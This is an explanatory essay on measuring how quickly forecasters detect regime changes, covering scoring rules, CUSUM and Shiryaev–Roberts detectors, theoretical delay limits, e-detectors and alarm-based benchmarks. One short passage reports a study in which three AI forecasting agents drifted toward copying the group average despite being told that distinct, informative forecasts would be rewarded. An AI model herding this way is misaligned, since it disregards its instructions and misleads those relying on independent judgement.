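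The solution is to divide by the question's scheduled length even if it ends early. Metaculus does this by giving every forecaster 0 for the time between an early ending and the planned closing date. Someone who correctly forecast an early event can therefore get a surprisingly small score, and people complain about this often enough that the site's FAQ has an entry on it. Dividing by the scheduled length also resolves Pruss's worry for forecasting questions, since on each day the forecaster knows that the question is still open and how much that day counts toward the score.

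Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the flaw for years and had pointed it out to IARPA during the original tournament, but that the other participants had voted against correcting it. The company's selected "superforecasters" work on a platform that uses a proper scoring rule. According to the public site's FAQ, last updated in June 2024, scores there are still averaged over the days with a standing forecast, and questions close when the event occurs.

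Sempere and Lawsen point to a Good Judgment Open question on whether the Thai prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office, where the crowd's early probabilities look too high. They doubt that forecasters were deliberately gaming the score. Forecasters may learn from the scores they get, or those who happen to start high may end up with the best scores.

Inflation can persist even under a proper rule, because forecasters like to get their reward soon. A forecaster whom Sempere and Lawsen quote admitted as much about a question on an antitrust lawsuit: a yes would bring many points, whereas a no could come only years later, by which time the score would no longer matter to them. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out the effect. If a forecaster values an early payoff at 1 + *r* times a late one, then a yes that comes early weighs more than a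 no, and the best report becomes

(*q* + *er*) / (1 + *er*),

where *e* is the chance that the event happens early. For a true 20%, all of it early, and *r* = 10%, the best report is 21.6%.

They then looked at Metaculus, comparing 775 questions with a fixed date, such as an election, with 798 that could resolve early, but only as a yes. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. The difference persisted after they adjusted for topic and compared each of 202 forecasters' records on the two types of question. It also persisted when they counted only each person's first forecast on a question, so failure to update forecasts can't be the main cause.

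Impatience is harder to establish as the cause. Hoga and Lehmann note that forecasts were too low on the few questions that ask whether something will *not* happen, as their theory predicts, and they find it implausible that a mental bias would flip in this way. But a tendency to expect drama would produce the same pattern, because someone who overrates the chance that a minister will be dismissed also underrates the chance that the minister will stay.

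Whatever the cause, inflated forecasts distort measures of detection speed because they reach any alarm threshold sooner than honest ones. Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to withhold all rewards, including those for events that have already happened, until a date fixed in advance. This works less well when the reward is reputation, because the public applauds a correct prediction at once.

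### Copying the crowd

Comparative scores can reward forecasters who know nothing about a question and copy the crowd. If two forecasters say 20% and 80%, their Brier scores average 0.34 whichever way the question resolves, while a newcomer who enters their average of 50% gets a better score of 0.25. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, in general, copying the crowd's average never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and scores better whenever they disagree. One of the two authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster at the time, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within months just by entering the crowd's median.

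Copying slows the crowd's response to news because copiers rarely revise their forecasts, so their old numbers stay in the average. A judge who measures an individual's delay against the crowd's is therefore using a late benchmark.

Metaculus tries to prevent copying by hiding the crowd's forecast during the opening days of many tournament questions, and sometimes by giving those days more weight in the coverage. AI agents copy too. Goel and colleagues ran three identical DeepSeek V3.2 agents together, showed each the group's average forecast, and told them that a peer score would reward forecasts that were informative and different from the crowd's. The agents' forecasts still converged, but they drifted apart when the same agents ran separately.

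### Forecasting the date itself

Forecasters can predict when the next recession will begin instead of whether one will begin by June. Each forecast then gives a probability for every date. Scoring it is easy once the recession has begun, but the judge may have to score some forecasts before then.

Scoring only the events that have occurred recreates the forecaster's dilemma, as Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) show in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and gave two forecasters the same information. "HighInfoHannah" used it correctly, while "PessimisticPenny" always expected failure too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, Penny scored better than Hannah (0.237 against 0.315, where lower is better).

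The solution is again the threshold-weighted CRPS, with dates as the thresholds. The judge fixes a cutoff and, for each date up to it, takes the Brier score of the forecast that the event will have happened by then. Suppose that the cutoff is four months and a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a recession by the end of month 1, 20% by month 2, 30% by month 3 and 40% by month 4. If no recession has begun by the cutoff, the score is

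0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.30.

If one begins in month 3, the last two answers are yes, and the score is

0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.90.

Both cases count, and the forecaster's beliefs about later dates don't matter. With a six-month cutoff in the simulation, Hannah scored 0.232 and Penny 0.275, which ranks them correctly.

The cutoff can still change which of two imperfect forecasters scores better. "OptimisticOmar", who had good information but whose predicted failure dates were always too late, beat the less informed but unbiased "ModInfoMuli" with a six-month cutoff and lost to him with a twelve-month one. The judge should therefore choose the cutoff before seeing the forecasts and match it to the dates when someone has to make a decision.

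The forecast's median date can still be scored fairly, but some other summaries, such as the average date, can't. Two forecasters can agree on everything up to the cutoff and still have quite different averages because they expect different things afterwards.

The method works well for rare events. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology used it to compare two systems that forecast when rivers near Sydney would reach flood level, over a seven-day horizon. In more than 81% of cases the river did not reach even the minor flood level in that time, but the Bureau could still rank the systems, which had average scores of 3.29 and 3.74 hours.

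Questions about when an event will happen have the same incentive problem as other questions that can end early. Hoga and Lehmann prove that if forecasters are rewarded when the event happens, an impatient forecaster does best by shifting the whole distribution towards earlier dates. Rewarding everyone at the cutoff avoids this.

### Market scoring rules: paying for the move

A market scoring rule, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, lets anyone change a single shared forecast. Once the outcome is known, the rule pays each person the improvement their change made to the forecast's score, or charges them if the change made it worse. Nobody has to keep the forecast up to date, because a person who changes it once and leaves is not charged if it later becomes outdated.

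In the running example, such a market would start with a shared forecast of 20%. On the changed question, D moves the forecast to 80% on day 41 and earns 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60. A reaches the same opinion two days later and earns nothing, because the forecast is already at 80%. B moves it to 95% on day 61 and earns 0.04 − 0.0025 = 0.0375. The payments always add up to the difference between the opening and closing scores, however many people take part.

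Speed affects the payments here only by changing the order of the forecasts. D would earn the same 0.60 for beating A by an hour or by a month.

False alarms can also carry a smaller penalty. If D pushes a calm question up to 80% and somebody else moves it back to 20%, D loses 0.60 and the other person gains it. If D moves it back first, D's loss and gain cancel. Under time averaging, the same ten days at 80% would add 0.06 to D's score on that question, whoever ended the alarm.

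## How fast a change can be detected at a given false-alarm rate

A forecaster can look slow on any of these scores even if it detected changes as quickly as the data allowed. When readings are noisy, a new regime looks like chance variation at first, and it takes time to gather enough evidence to tell them apart. Statisticians have worked out the shortest average delay that any rule can achieve on a given stream of data without exceeding a given false-alarm rate. Subtracting this minimum from a forecaster's average delay gives the avoidable part.

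### Adding up the evidence: CUSUM

The likelihood ratio of a reading is its probability under the new regime divided by its probability under the old one. Its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood ratio, is positive when the reading favours the new regime and negative when it favours the old. The evidence from a series of independent readings is the sum of their log-likelihood ratios.

Suppose that readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that their mean moves from 0 to *δ*. The log-likelihood ratio of a reading *x* is then

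*δ*(*x* − *δ*/2).

Any reading above the midpoint between the two means counts towards a change, and any reading below it counts against.

In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. It adds each new log-likelihood ratio to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The reset prevents evidence against an earlier change from counting against a change that begins today. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) write the CUSUM total as the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios from any start date to the present.

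*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on quality control, has a simulated series short enough to follow by hand. The first seven measurements come from the old regime, and from the eighth onwards the mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher. The table gives each measurement, *x*, in standard deviations from the old mean. The CUSUM is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, so each measurement adds *x* − 0.5 to it.

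| Reading | *x* | Evidence | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | −2.46 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.64 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | −1.45 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 5.91 |

With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes at reading 12, the fifth reading of the new regime. With a threshold of 4, it comes at reading 10. A rule that reacts only to single readings more than three standard deviations from the mean would have raised no alarm.

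The alarm is correct, but the estimated start of the change is six readings too early. The CUSUM total was last zero after reading 1, which puts the estimate at reading 2. Starting the sum at reading 8 gives 5.77, almost as much as the 5.91 from starting at reading 2.

### What to assume about when a change may come

CUSUM assumes nothing about the timing of a change. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev took a different approach in the early 1960s. He assumed that, as long as no change has happened, each new reading has the same small chance *p* of being the first from the new regime. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the change has already come. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, give a simple way to compute it. Start from *R* = 0, and at each reading with likelihood ratio Λ replace *R* by

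(1 + *R*) × Λ / (1 − *p*).

The probability that the change has come is *R* / (*R* + 1/*p*). Shiryaev's procedure raises an alarm when this probability crosses a threshold.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is the limiting case as *p* shrinks to zero and every start date becomes equally likely. Each update sets *R* to (1 + *R*) × Λ, and the procedure raises an alarm when *R* reaches a threshold. *R* is the sum of the likelihood ratios for all possible start dates, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest.

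Applied to the same series, the two procedures give:

| Reading | Shiryaev–Roberts *R* | Probability of a change, *p* = 1/100 | Probability of a change, *p* = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 16% | 2% |
| 7 | 4 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 22 | 19% | 2% |
| 9 | 94 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 369 | 80% | 27% |
| 11 | 700 | 88% | 41% |
| 12 | 1,777 | 95% | 64% |

The last two columns could be the records of two forecasters who saw the same data, reasoned perfectly, and disagreed only about how often regimes change. With an alarm threshold of 75%, the forecaster who expects a change about once in 100 readings raises the alarm at reading 10, while the other has still not done so by reading 12. If changes really come once in 1,000 readings, the slower forecaster is better.

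Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm when the probability that a change has occurred reaches a threshold. If the probability is calibrated and the threshold is 95%, at most one alarm in twenty is false on average.

### Measures of delay and of false alarms

The theory uses three measures of delay and one main measure of false alarms, the average run length, which is the mean number of readings before the first alarm when nothing changes.

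| Measure of delay | What it averages | What it takes the worst case over |
|---|---|---|
| Lorden's | delay, given the readings before the change | every change date and every possible history of readings before it |
| Pollak's | delay, over runs with no alarm before the change | every change date |
| Shiryaev's | delay, over runs with no alarm before the change and over the assumed distribution of change dates | nothing |

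Shiryaev paired his measure with the probability of a false alarm (an alarm before the change) instead of with a run length.

In the series above, the CUSUM stood at 0.14 when the regime changed, so nearly all the evidence for an alarm had to come from later readings. If the change had come just after reading 4, the total would have started at 2.13 and the alarm would probably have come sooner. Lorden's measure assumes the least helpful history, which for CUSUM is a total of zero. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky find this too pessimistic and prefer Pollak's measure.

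The theoretical limit applies to the worst-case delay, which is also why a head start does not beat it. A CUSUM that begins at half its threshold detects a one-standard-deviation shift in 6.35 readings on average instead of 10.4, while its average run before a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430. But it is that fast only if the change is present from the beginning, because the advantage disappears once the total falls back to zero.

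The first false alarm can come well before the average run length. For independent readings and common detectors, the time to the first false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so the chance of one within *m* readings is about 1 − e^(−*m*/*γ*), where *γ* is the average run length. A detector with an average run length of 168 weekly readings raises a false alarm about once in three years, but has roughly a 27% chance of raising one in the first year.

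These measures only cover the time up to the first alarm, but forecasters keep forecasting after a false alarm. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe a version in which the detector restarts after each alarm and the real change comes only after many false alarms. In that version, Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay of all detectors with the same average time between false alarms.

### Why the delay grows with the logarithm of the run length

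The information per observation, *I*, is the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading from the new regime. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a shift of *δ* standard deviations it is *δ*²/2. With a run length of *γ*, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

ln *γ* / *I* readings.

One half of the argument shows that a detector can be this fast. Under the old regime, the likelihood ratio of the readings since any fixed start date begins at 1, and its expected value after the next reading equals its current value, because probabilities under the new regime must add up to 1. A positive quantity with these properties has at most a 1/*γ* chance of ever reaching *γ*. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the log-likelihood ratio since any start date reaches ln *γ*. Each reading adds one start date, so false alarms come no more often than about once in *γ* readings. After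 a change, the log-likelihood ratio since the change grows by *I* per reading on average, so it reaches ln *γ* after about ln *γ* / *I* readings.

The other half shows that nothing can be faster. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove it by cutting time into blocks slightly shorter than ln *γ* / *I*:

1. If false alarms are as rare as the run length requires, there is some block of *f* readings in which the chance of a false alarm, given none before, is at most *f*/*γ*.
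2. Suppose that the change comes at the start of that block. An alarm in the block can be more probable than before only by a factor equal to the likelihood ratio of the readings in it.
3. In so few readings the likelihood ratio almost never gets near *γ*. Multiplying *f*/*γ* by it still gives a number close to zero.
4. The detector will therefore almost certainly still be silent when the block ends.

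The argument does not depend on how the detector works, so it applies equally to a formula, an economist and an AI agent, as long as they see only these readings.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM reaches the limit on his measure as *γ* grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal on Lorden's measure at every run length. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky had no general solution to report for Pollak's measure in 2011, but a Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a well-chosen starting value approaches the optimum as the run length grows. All these results assume independent readings and exact knowledge of both regimes.

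### A shift of one standard deviation

The software company SAS publishes tables of CUSUM run lengths. For a detector tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, they give:

| Threshold | Run length, watching for rises and falls | Run length, watching for rises only | Average delay | ln *γ* / *I*, rises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 335 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 465 | 931 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

A detector that checks for both rises and falls raises false alarms twice as often as one that checks for only one of them. It is no slower to detect a change, because checking for falls rarely interferes with detecting a rise.

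The actual delays are about three readings shorter than ln *γ* / *I*, which is supposed to be a lower limit. The formula is only the leading term of the true limit, and Liang and colleagues give a fuller version that subtracts a constant from ln *γ*. The constant matters less as run lengths grow, but at run lengths of a few hundred it accounts for a quarter of the delay the formula gives. The formula predicts differences in delay more accurately. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 multiplies the run length by about 2.8, which should add 2.04 readings to the delay, and the tables give 2.00. Doubling the run length adds about 1.4 readings.

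An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses, supplies the constant. For this shift, with *b* equal to the threshold plus 1.166, it gives

run length ≈ 2(e^*b* − *b* − 1) and delay ≈ 2(e^(−*b*) + *b* − 1).

At a threshold of 5, this gives 938 and 10.3, close to the values in the tables. The 1.166 is added because the total usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it.

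Because CUSUM is exactly optimal on Lorden's measure, no rule that watches for this rise with a run length of 931 can have a worst-case average delay below the tabulated 10.4 readings. This limit applies to averages, so a single quick detection like the one in the series above does not violate it. For a monthly statistic, 931 readings span 78 years and 10.4 readings span most of a year. A forecaster who almost never raises a false alarm and notices such a shift after nine months is not slow by this standard.

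Small shifts take much longer to detect. With a threshold of 5, the same detector needs an average of 38 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and about 140 for a quarter, compared with 4 for a shift of two. Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* that the amount subtracted from each reading should be half the shift one wants to catch. This helps a little: subtracting 0.25 with a threshold of 8 cuts the delay for the half-deviation shift to 29 readings, with an average of 368 readings between false alarms when monitoring for shifts in both directions. For large shifts, the choice of detector hardly matters. A rule that raises an alarm only when a reading is at least three standard deviations from the mean takes 44 readings to catch a one-deviation shift, but it catches a three-deviation shift in 2.0, slightly faster than CUSUM's 2.6.

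The minimum detection delay depends on which data the forecaster uses. Information from independent sources adds up, so a forecaster who watches two equally informative series can detect a change about twice as fast as one who watches either alone. A forecaster who detects a change faster than the minimum computed from the unemployment rate alone may have read news about layoffs. The judge has to decide which data the forecaster could reasonably have used and compute the minimum from those.

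### A change of slope

Every reading after a level shift carries the same amount of information. Measures of AI progress involve slope changes instead, and the first readings after a slope change carry almost no information because the old and new lines start from the same point and move apart gradually. For such cases, Liang and colleagues add up the information reading by reading, and the shortest delay is roughly the time at which the total reaches ln *γ*.

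Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *r* the number of readings per unit of time, and *δ* now the change in slope per unit of time. The delay follows in four steps:

1. The *j*th reading after the change comes at time *j*/*r*, when the new line is *δj*/*r* away from the old one.
2. That reading carries information (*δj*/*r*)² / (2*σ*²).
3. The squares of the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to about *n*³/3, so *n* readings carry about *δ*²*n*³ / (6*σ*²*r*²).
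4. Setting this equal to ln *γ*, and writing *n* = *rt*, gives the delay

*t* ≈ (6*σ*² ln *γ* / (*rδ*²))^(1/3).

Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, derived the same cube root while studying sensors on machines that wear out, and proved that no detector does better in the limit of large *γ*.

In an earlier example, a series' growth speeds up from 2 to 3 a month. Suppose the noise in its monthly readings has a standard deviation of 3, and one false alarm every ten years is acceptable, so *γ* is 120. The shortest delay is then (6 × 9 × 4.79)^(1/3), or 6.4 months. A forecaster who took a year to notice the change would be about half a year slower than necessary.

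Because of the cube root, the delay in detecting a change in slope falls slowly as the noise falls or the change grows. Halving the noise, or doubling the change in slope, shortens the delay by 37%, whereas halving the noise cuts the delay for a level shift to a quarter. Reading the series twice a month instead of once shortens the delay by 21% if *γ* stays at 120 readings, but 120 readings would then span only five years. Keeping false alarms to one in ten years reduces the gain to 17%. With monthly readings, allowing only one false alarm a century instead of one a decade lengthens the delay by 14%, to 7.3 months.

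The formula assumes that the detector knows the old line, the noise distribution and the new slope exactly. It also assumes that the noise is normal, independent from one reading to the next, and equally spread before and after the change. The two lines must meet at the change. Like the formula for level shifts, this one gives only the leading term.

Knowing the old line exactly is the least realistic of these conditions. Cao and colleagues suggest fitting a line to past data and subtracting it. In the monthly example, a line fitted to only twelve past readings and extended six months ahead has a standard error of about 3, as large as the noise in a single reading. The real acceleration has moved the series by only 6 by then. The error also does not average out as the noise does, because it shifts neighbouring readings in the same direction.

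Cao and colleagues warn against running an ordinary CUSUM on the month-to-month changes. Differencing turns a new slope into a level shift, but it also doubles the variance of the noise. In the example, treating the monthly changes as independent gives 1/36 of a unit of information per change, which raises ln *γ* / *I* from 6.4 months to 172. Running a detector built for level shifts on the original series delays detection much less. In their simulations, such a detector was almost as fast as one built for slopes, but it was much worse at estimating when the change began.

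Other shapes of change have different limits. At the start of an epidemic wave, cases grow exponentially and information accumulates so fast that the delay grows only with the logarithm of ln *γ*. If a change fades so that the information in each reading shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, the total information grows so slowly that, as Liang and colleagues point out, detectors perform very badly.

### When the new regime is unknown

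Forecasters rarely know in advance how large a change will be, so the standard method is the generalised likelihood ratio. For each possible start date, the detector finds the size of shift that best fits the readings since then, and uses the log-likelihood ratio for that size. If the readings are normal with standard deviation 1, and mean 0 before the change, this ratio is *S*²/(2*n*), where *S* is the sum of the *n* readings since the start date.

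In the series above, readings 8 to 10 average 1.90, so their generalised log-likelihood ratio is 5.42. The CUSUM, tuned to a shift of 1, gives them only 4.20. But a detector that estimates the shift size from the data can also fit noise better, so it needs a higher threshold for the same run length. Liang and colleagues prove that the resulting extra delay becomes negligible relative to the total delay as the run length grows. An alternative is to average the likelihood ratio over a range of plausible shift sizes.

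These methods have to keep re-examining old readings, so in practice they use only a fixed window of recent ones. If the window is shorter than the shortest achievable detection delay, it holds too little evidence to cross the threshold, and a slow change may never be detected.

Generalised likelihood ratios still assume that the old regime is known and that the readings follow a distribution with a known form. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) removed both requirements in *E-detectors*, using basketball results as their running example. Their method can be understood as a series of bets. Suppose that a yes/no reading, coded as 1 or 0, is yes at most half the time under the old regime. A gambler stakes a dollar, which is multiplied by 1.4 on each yes and by 0.6 on each no. Under the old regime, the gambler cannot expect to gain, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop.

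Now suppose the gambler adds a new dollar before every reading. After *t* readings they have put in *t* dollars, and under the old regime their expected wealth is at most *t* dollars. If the alarm sounds when their wealth first reaches *A*, they hold at least *A* at that moment, so the expected number of readings until a false alarm is at least *A*. This bound involves no approximation and assumes nothing about the distribution beyond the limit on its average. An e-detector is any statistic whose expected value under the old regime, at any stopping time, is at most the expected number of readings so far. Shiryaev–Roberts is a special case in which the likelihood ratio sets the payoffs.

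The guarantee covers short periods as well. The chance of a false alarm within the first *m* readings is at most *m*/*A*.

Detection is slower when the old regime is known less precisely, and Ram and Ramdas worked out by how much. If the old regime could be any member of a class, the limit is still ln *γ* / *I*, but *I* is now the information that separates the new regime from the member of the class most like it. They also built a detector that reaches this limit for any readings confined to a fixed range, such as percentages. Suppose the share of yes readings rises to 70%. If the old share was known only to be at most 50%, *I* is 0.082, and with a run length of 1,000 the delay is about 84 readings. If the old share was known to be exactly 30%, *I* is 0.339 and the delay is about 20 readings, so experts may be quick largely because they know precisely what is normal.

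The gambler in this example still has to know that an average of up to 50% is normal and anything above it is not. Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove this requirement in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. Their detector keeps a separate wealth for each candidate description of how the data behave when nothing has changed. It raises an alarm only when the smallest wealth reaches the threshold, so that none of the descriptions still fits. They credit Gulaguli and colleagues (2025) with another approach, which learns the old regime from the data and allows each reading to depend on earlier ones.

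For a shift in the average of readings with well-behaved noise, Saha and Ramdas show that their detector's delay is, to leading order, at most ln *γ* divided by *δ*²/2. This holds only if the calm period before the change is much longer than the delay. If the change comes before the first reading, the readings look the same as if there had been no change.

A stricter requirement is that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most, say, 5%. This adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of how long the calm has lasted. The average delay becomes infinite, because a detector with at least a 95% chance of staying silent forever in any calm world must also have some chance of staying silent forever after a change. Run-length constraints avoid this by allowing an occasional false alarm.

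## Turning a forecast into alarms and scoring delay against false alarms

The lower limit on detection delay applies to rules that raise alarms, but most forecasters give probabilities. To compare forecasters' delays with that limit or with each other, a judge must first decide which probabilities count as an alarm.

### From probabilities to alarms

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 50%. Under the simplest rule, the alarm comes when the forecast first rises above it. A sustained-crossing rule waits until the forecast has stayed above it for a set number of days.
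2. Choose when an alarm ends, for example when the forecast falls below 30%. Without such a rule, a forecast that hovers around 50% raises a new alarm every few days.
3. Match each change to the first alarm after it, and measure the delay.
4. Count the alarms in calm periods and divide by the length of the calm time.
5. If the record ends without an alarm after a change, write down the delay as "at least" the time observed.
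6. Repeat with other thresholds.

Matching alarms to changes is simple when each record contains one change. *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* (2023) defines delay only for that case, because when a detector misses some of several changes, it is unclear which change an alarm belongs to. The judge also needs a rule for an alarm that is already active when the change occurs. One option is to count it as both a false alarm and a detection with zero delay, which penalizes the early alarm without recording the change as missed.

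Some researchers report the share of alarms that are false instead of the number of false alarms per unit of calm time. That share depends on how often changes happen, even if the detector stays the same. If a detector catches every change and raises one false alarm a year, 50% of its alarms are false when there is one change a year, and about 91% when there is one a decade.

Forecasters who miss the most changes can look fastest if the judge leaves those misses out of the average delay. Suppose that G and H each face five changes and the judge watches each for 60 days. G detects three, after 3, 5 and 8 days, and misses two. H detects all five, after 3, 5, 8, 20 and 40 days. If the judge drops the missed changes, G's average delay is 5.3 days and H's is 15.2. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (Kor, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) sets the alarm time to infinity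 when the threshold is never crossed, which would make G's average infinite. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* (2021), on detecting disease outbreaks, gives a missed outbreak a delay equal to its length. If the judge similarly counts each of G's misses as 60 days, G's average is 27.2 days, which is too low but ranks G behind H.

Statisticians call such delays censored because the judge knows only that they exceed some value. The median can often still be calculated, and here it is 8 days for both forecasters. If the judge watched some changes for longer than others, the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, counts each missed change only for as long as the judge watched it.

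### The activity monitoring curve

The curve of delay against false alarms comes from *Activity Monitoring* (Fawcett and Provost, 1999). Slides from a later talk of the same title (Provost, 2001) use telephone fraud as an example. A customer in Brooklyn makes a few daytime calls, and then calls from Boston start appearing on the account at 1:45 a.m. The phone company gains most from catching the fraud early. Provost notes that several alarms on one account are not equally valuable, and that false alarms should be counted per unit of time.

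Each threshold gives an average delay and a false-alarm rate, which together make one point on the curve. A good forecaster's curve runs close to the corner where both are zero. Because the threshold can be set anywhere, the curve depends only on how the forecast probabilities rank from lowest to highest. Someone who moves from 5% to 15% at every change can have the same curve as someone who moves from 20% to 80%. The curve measures how quickly forecasters detect changes even if their probabilities are consistently too low, but it cannot show that they are too low.

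Real curves often cross. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, compared ways of detecting blocked rain gauges, which are hard to spot because they report zero, the usual reading on a dry day. He simulated faults with known start dates by replacing the readings of working gauges with zeros from a chosen day onwards. The table shows the share of alarms that were false for two methods in Kenya, at several average delays. The FZ filter checks each gauge against its neighbours, and the US National Weather Service has apparently used it since at least 2006. Kernel regression predicts each gauge's rainfall from its neighbours.

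| Average delay | False share, FZ filter | False share, kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 87% | 45% |
| 45 days | 30% | 45% |
| 60 days | 25% | 15% |
| 90 days | 20% | 15% |

Kernel regression is better at 30 days, worse at 45 and better again at 60. The Kenyan test had only 23 gauges, and about one of them (5%) was faulty in each of the 20 runs, so small differences between the curves mean little.

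The area under the curve gives a single score, but the full area includes false-alarm rates that nobody would accept. *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance* counts only the part where the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

The simplest fair way to compare forecasters is to set them all to the same false-alarm rate and measure each one's delay. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for droughts. They trained a neural network to forecast rainfall and ran a CUSUM on a measure of how its internal state was changing. They compared this with a CUSUM on a standard drought index, which adds up about three months of rain. They set both thresholds using calm years outside the test, so that each detector would average one false alarm a year.

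| Drought | Median lead of the network over the index | Mean lead | Network earlier in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 140 days | 136 days | 92% of runs |
| Germany | 50 days | 64 days | 74% |
| Turkey | 13 days | −92 days | 54% |
| Taiwan | −17 days | −49 days | 48% |

In Turkey the network has the longer median lead but the shorter mean lead, because a few very late alarms pull its mean down. The table shows leads rather than delays because nobody can name the day a drought began. An alarm long before the drought, which should count as false, therefore counts as a long lead. With an average of one false alarm a year, the chance of at least one in any 140 days is about 32%. But the index was allowed the same false alarm rate, so luck cannot explain why the network so often raised its alarm first in Texas.

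Foo and Chang also simulated droughts with known start dates, so that they could measure the true delays, and set both detectors to an average of 500 days between false alarms. The network detected 92% of the droughts, after 65 days on average, and the index detected 83%, after 119 days. But the false-alarm ratio was 0.20 for the network and 0.11 for the index. Matching the detectors on calm data did not give them equal false alarms in the test, and part of the network's speed may come from its extra alarms. A judge should therefore count false alarms in the test and, if they differ, also report the delays at matched rates.

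The ranking of the same detectors reversed for sudden heavy rain. A CUSUM on rainfall itself detected 95% of these events, in about three days, while the network detected 14%, in about 19 days.

### The four forecasters again

The running example has 440 calm days: 40 before the change and 400 on the four calm questions. An alarm above 50% gives:

| Forecaster | Delay | False alarms in 440 calm days |
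|---|---|---|
| D | 0 days | 4 |
| A | 2 days | 0 |
| B | 20 days | 0 |
| C | at least 60 days | 0 |

A is better than B because it has a shorter delay and no more false alarms. If a false alarm counts as much as *k* days of delay, D's total is 4*k* days and A's is 2, so D beats A only if a false alarm counts as less than half a day of delay. D beats B if a false alarm counts as less than five days.

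This explains why D had a worse Brier score than B. A day of false alarm counted against D as much as a day of delay, and each of D's false alarms lasted ten days, so each one counted as much as ten days of delay.

A sustained-crossing rule that waits for an eleventh consecutive day above 50% removes all four of D's false alarms, because each lasted ten days. D then detects the real change on day 51, a delay of ten days. That is half of B's 20-day delay under the simple rule, also with no false alarms, but still longer than A's. However, the eleven-day threshold looks fitted to D's false alarms. For a fair comparison, the judge has to choose a rule for each forecaster in the same way, using earlier questions.

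### Scores that combine delay and false alarms

Shiryaev's approach, which the running example has just used in a simplified form, adds the two kinds of loss directly:

cost = probability of a false alarm + *c* × average delay

where *c* is the cost of a day's delay as a fraction of the cost of a false alarm. The score rewards a forecaster who waits exactly as long as the costs justify. Its main weakness is that someone has to choose *c*, and the ranking can depend on the choice, as it does for A and D. The original version also stops at the first alarm, so a forecaster who raises five false alarms before a change pays the same as one who raises a single false alarm.

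#### The Numenta benchmark

Numenta, a company that makes software for spotting unusual data, published a benchmark with its own scoring rule. Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, describe how it works. Each data file contains labelled anomalies, and each anomaly sits at the centre of a window. The windows in a file together cover 10% of its length. The first detection in a window earns a reward that depends on its position:

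reward = 2 / (1 + e^(5*y*)) − 1

Here *y* is the distance from the right end of the window, in window lengths, so it runs from −1 at the left end to 0 at the right. A detection scores 0.99 at the left end, 0.85 in the middle and 0 at the right end. After the window the value turns negative and soon approaches −1. The benchmark multiplies these negative values by a false-alarm weight, which is 0.11 as implied by the paper's worked example, and subtracts 1 for each window with no detection. It then rescales the total so that a detector that never raises an alarm gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. Two other scoring profiles penalise false alarms or misses more heavily.

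The rule was meant to reward early warning. Its window is centred on the anomaly, so an alarm well before the change earns more than one at the moment of the change. This makes sense for an engineer who wants warning before a machine fails, but when the rule is used to measure detection speed, it gives the highest reward to an alarm that is false by the usual definition.

The window also decides what counts as late. Take the changed question as a file of 100 days, so that the window covers ten days around day 41, and count only the first day of each alarm as a detection. The scores before rescaling are:

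| Forecaster | Reward for detection | Missed window | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.85 | 0 | −0.44 | 0.41 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |
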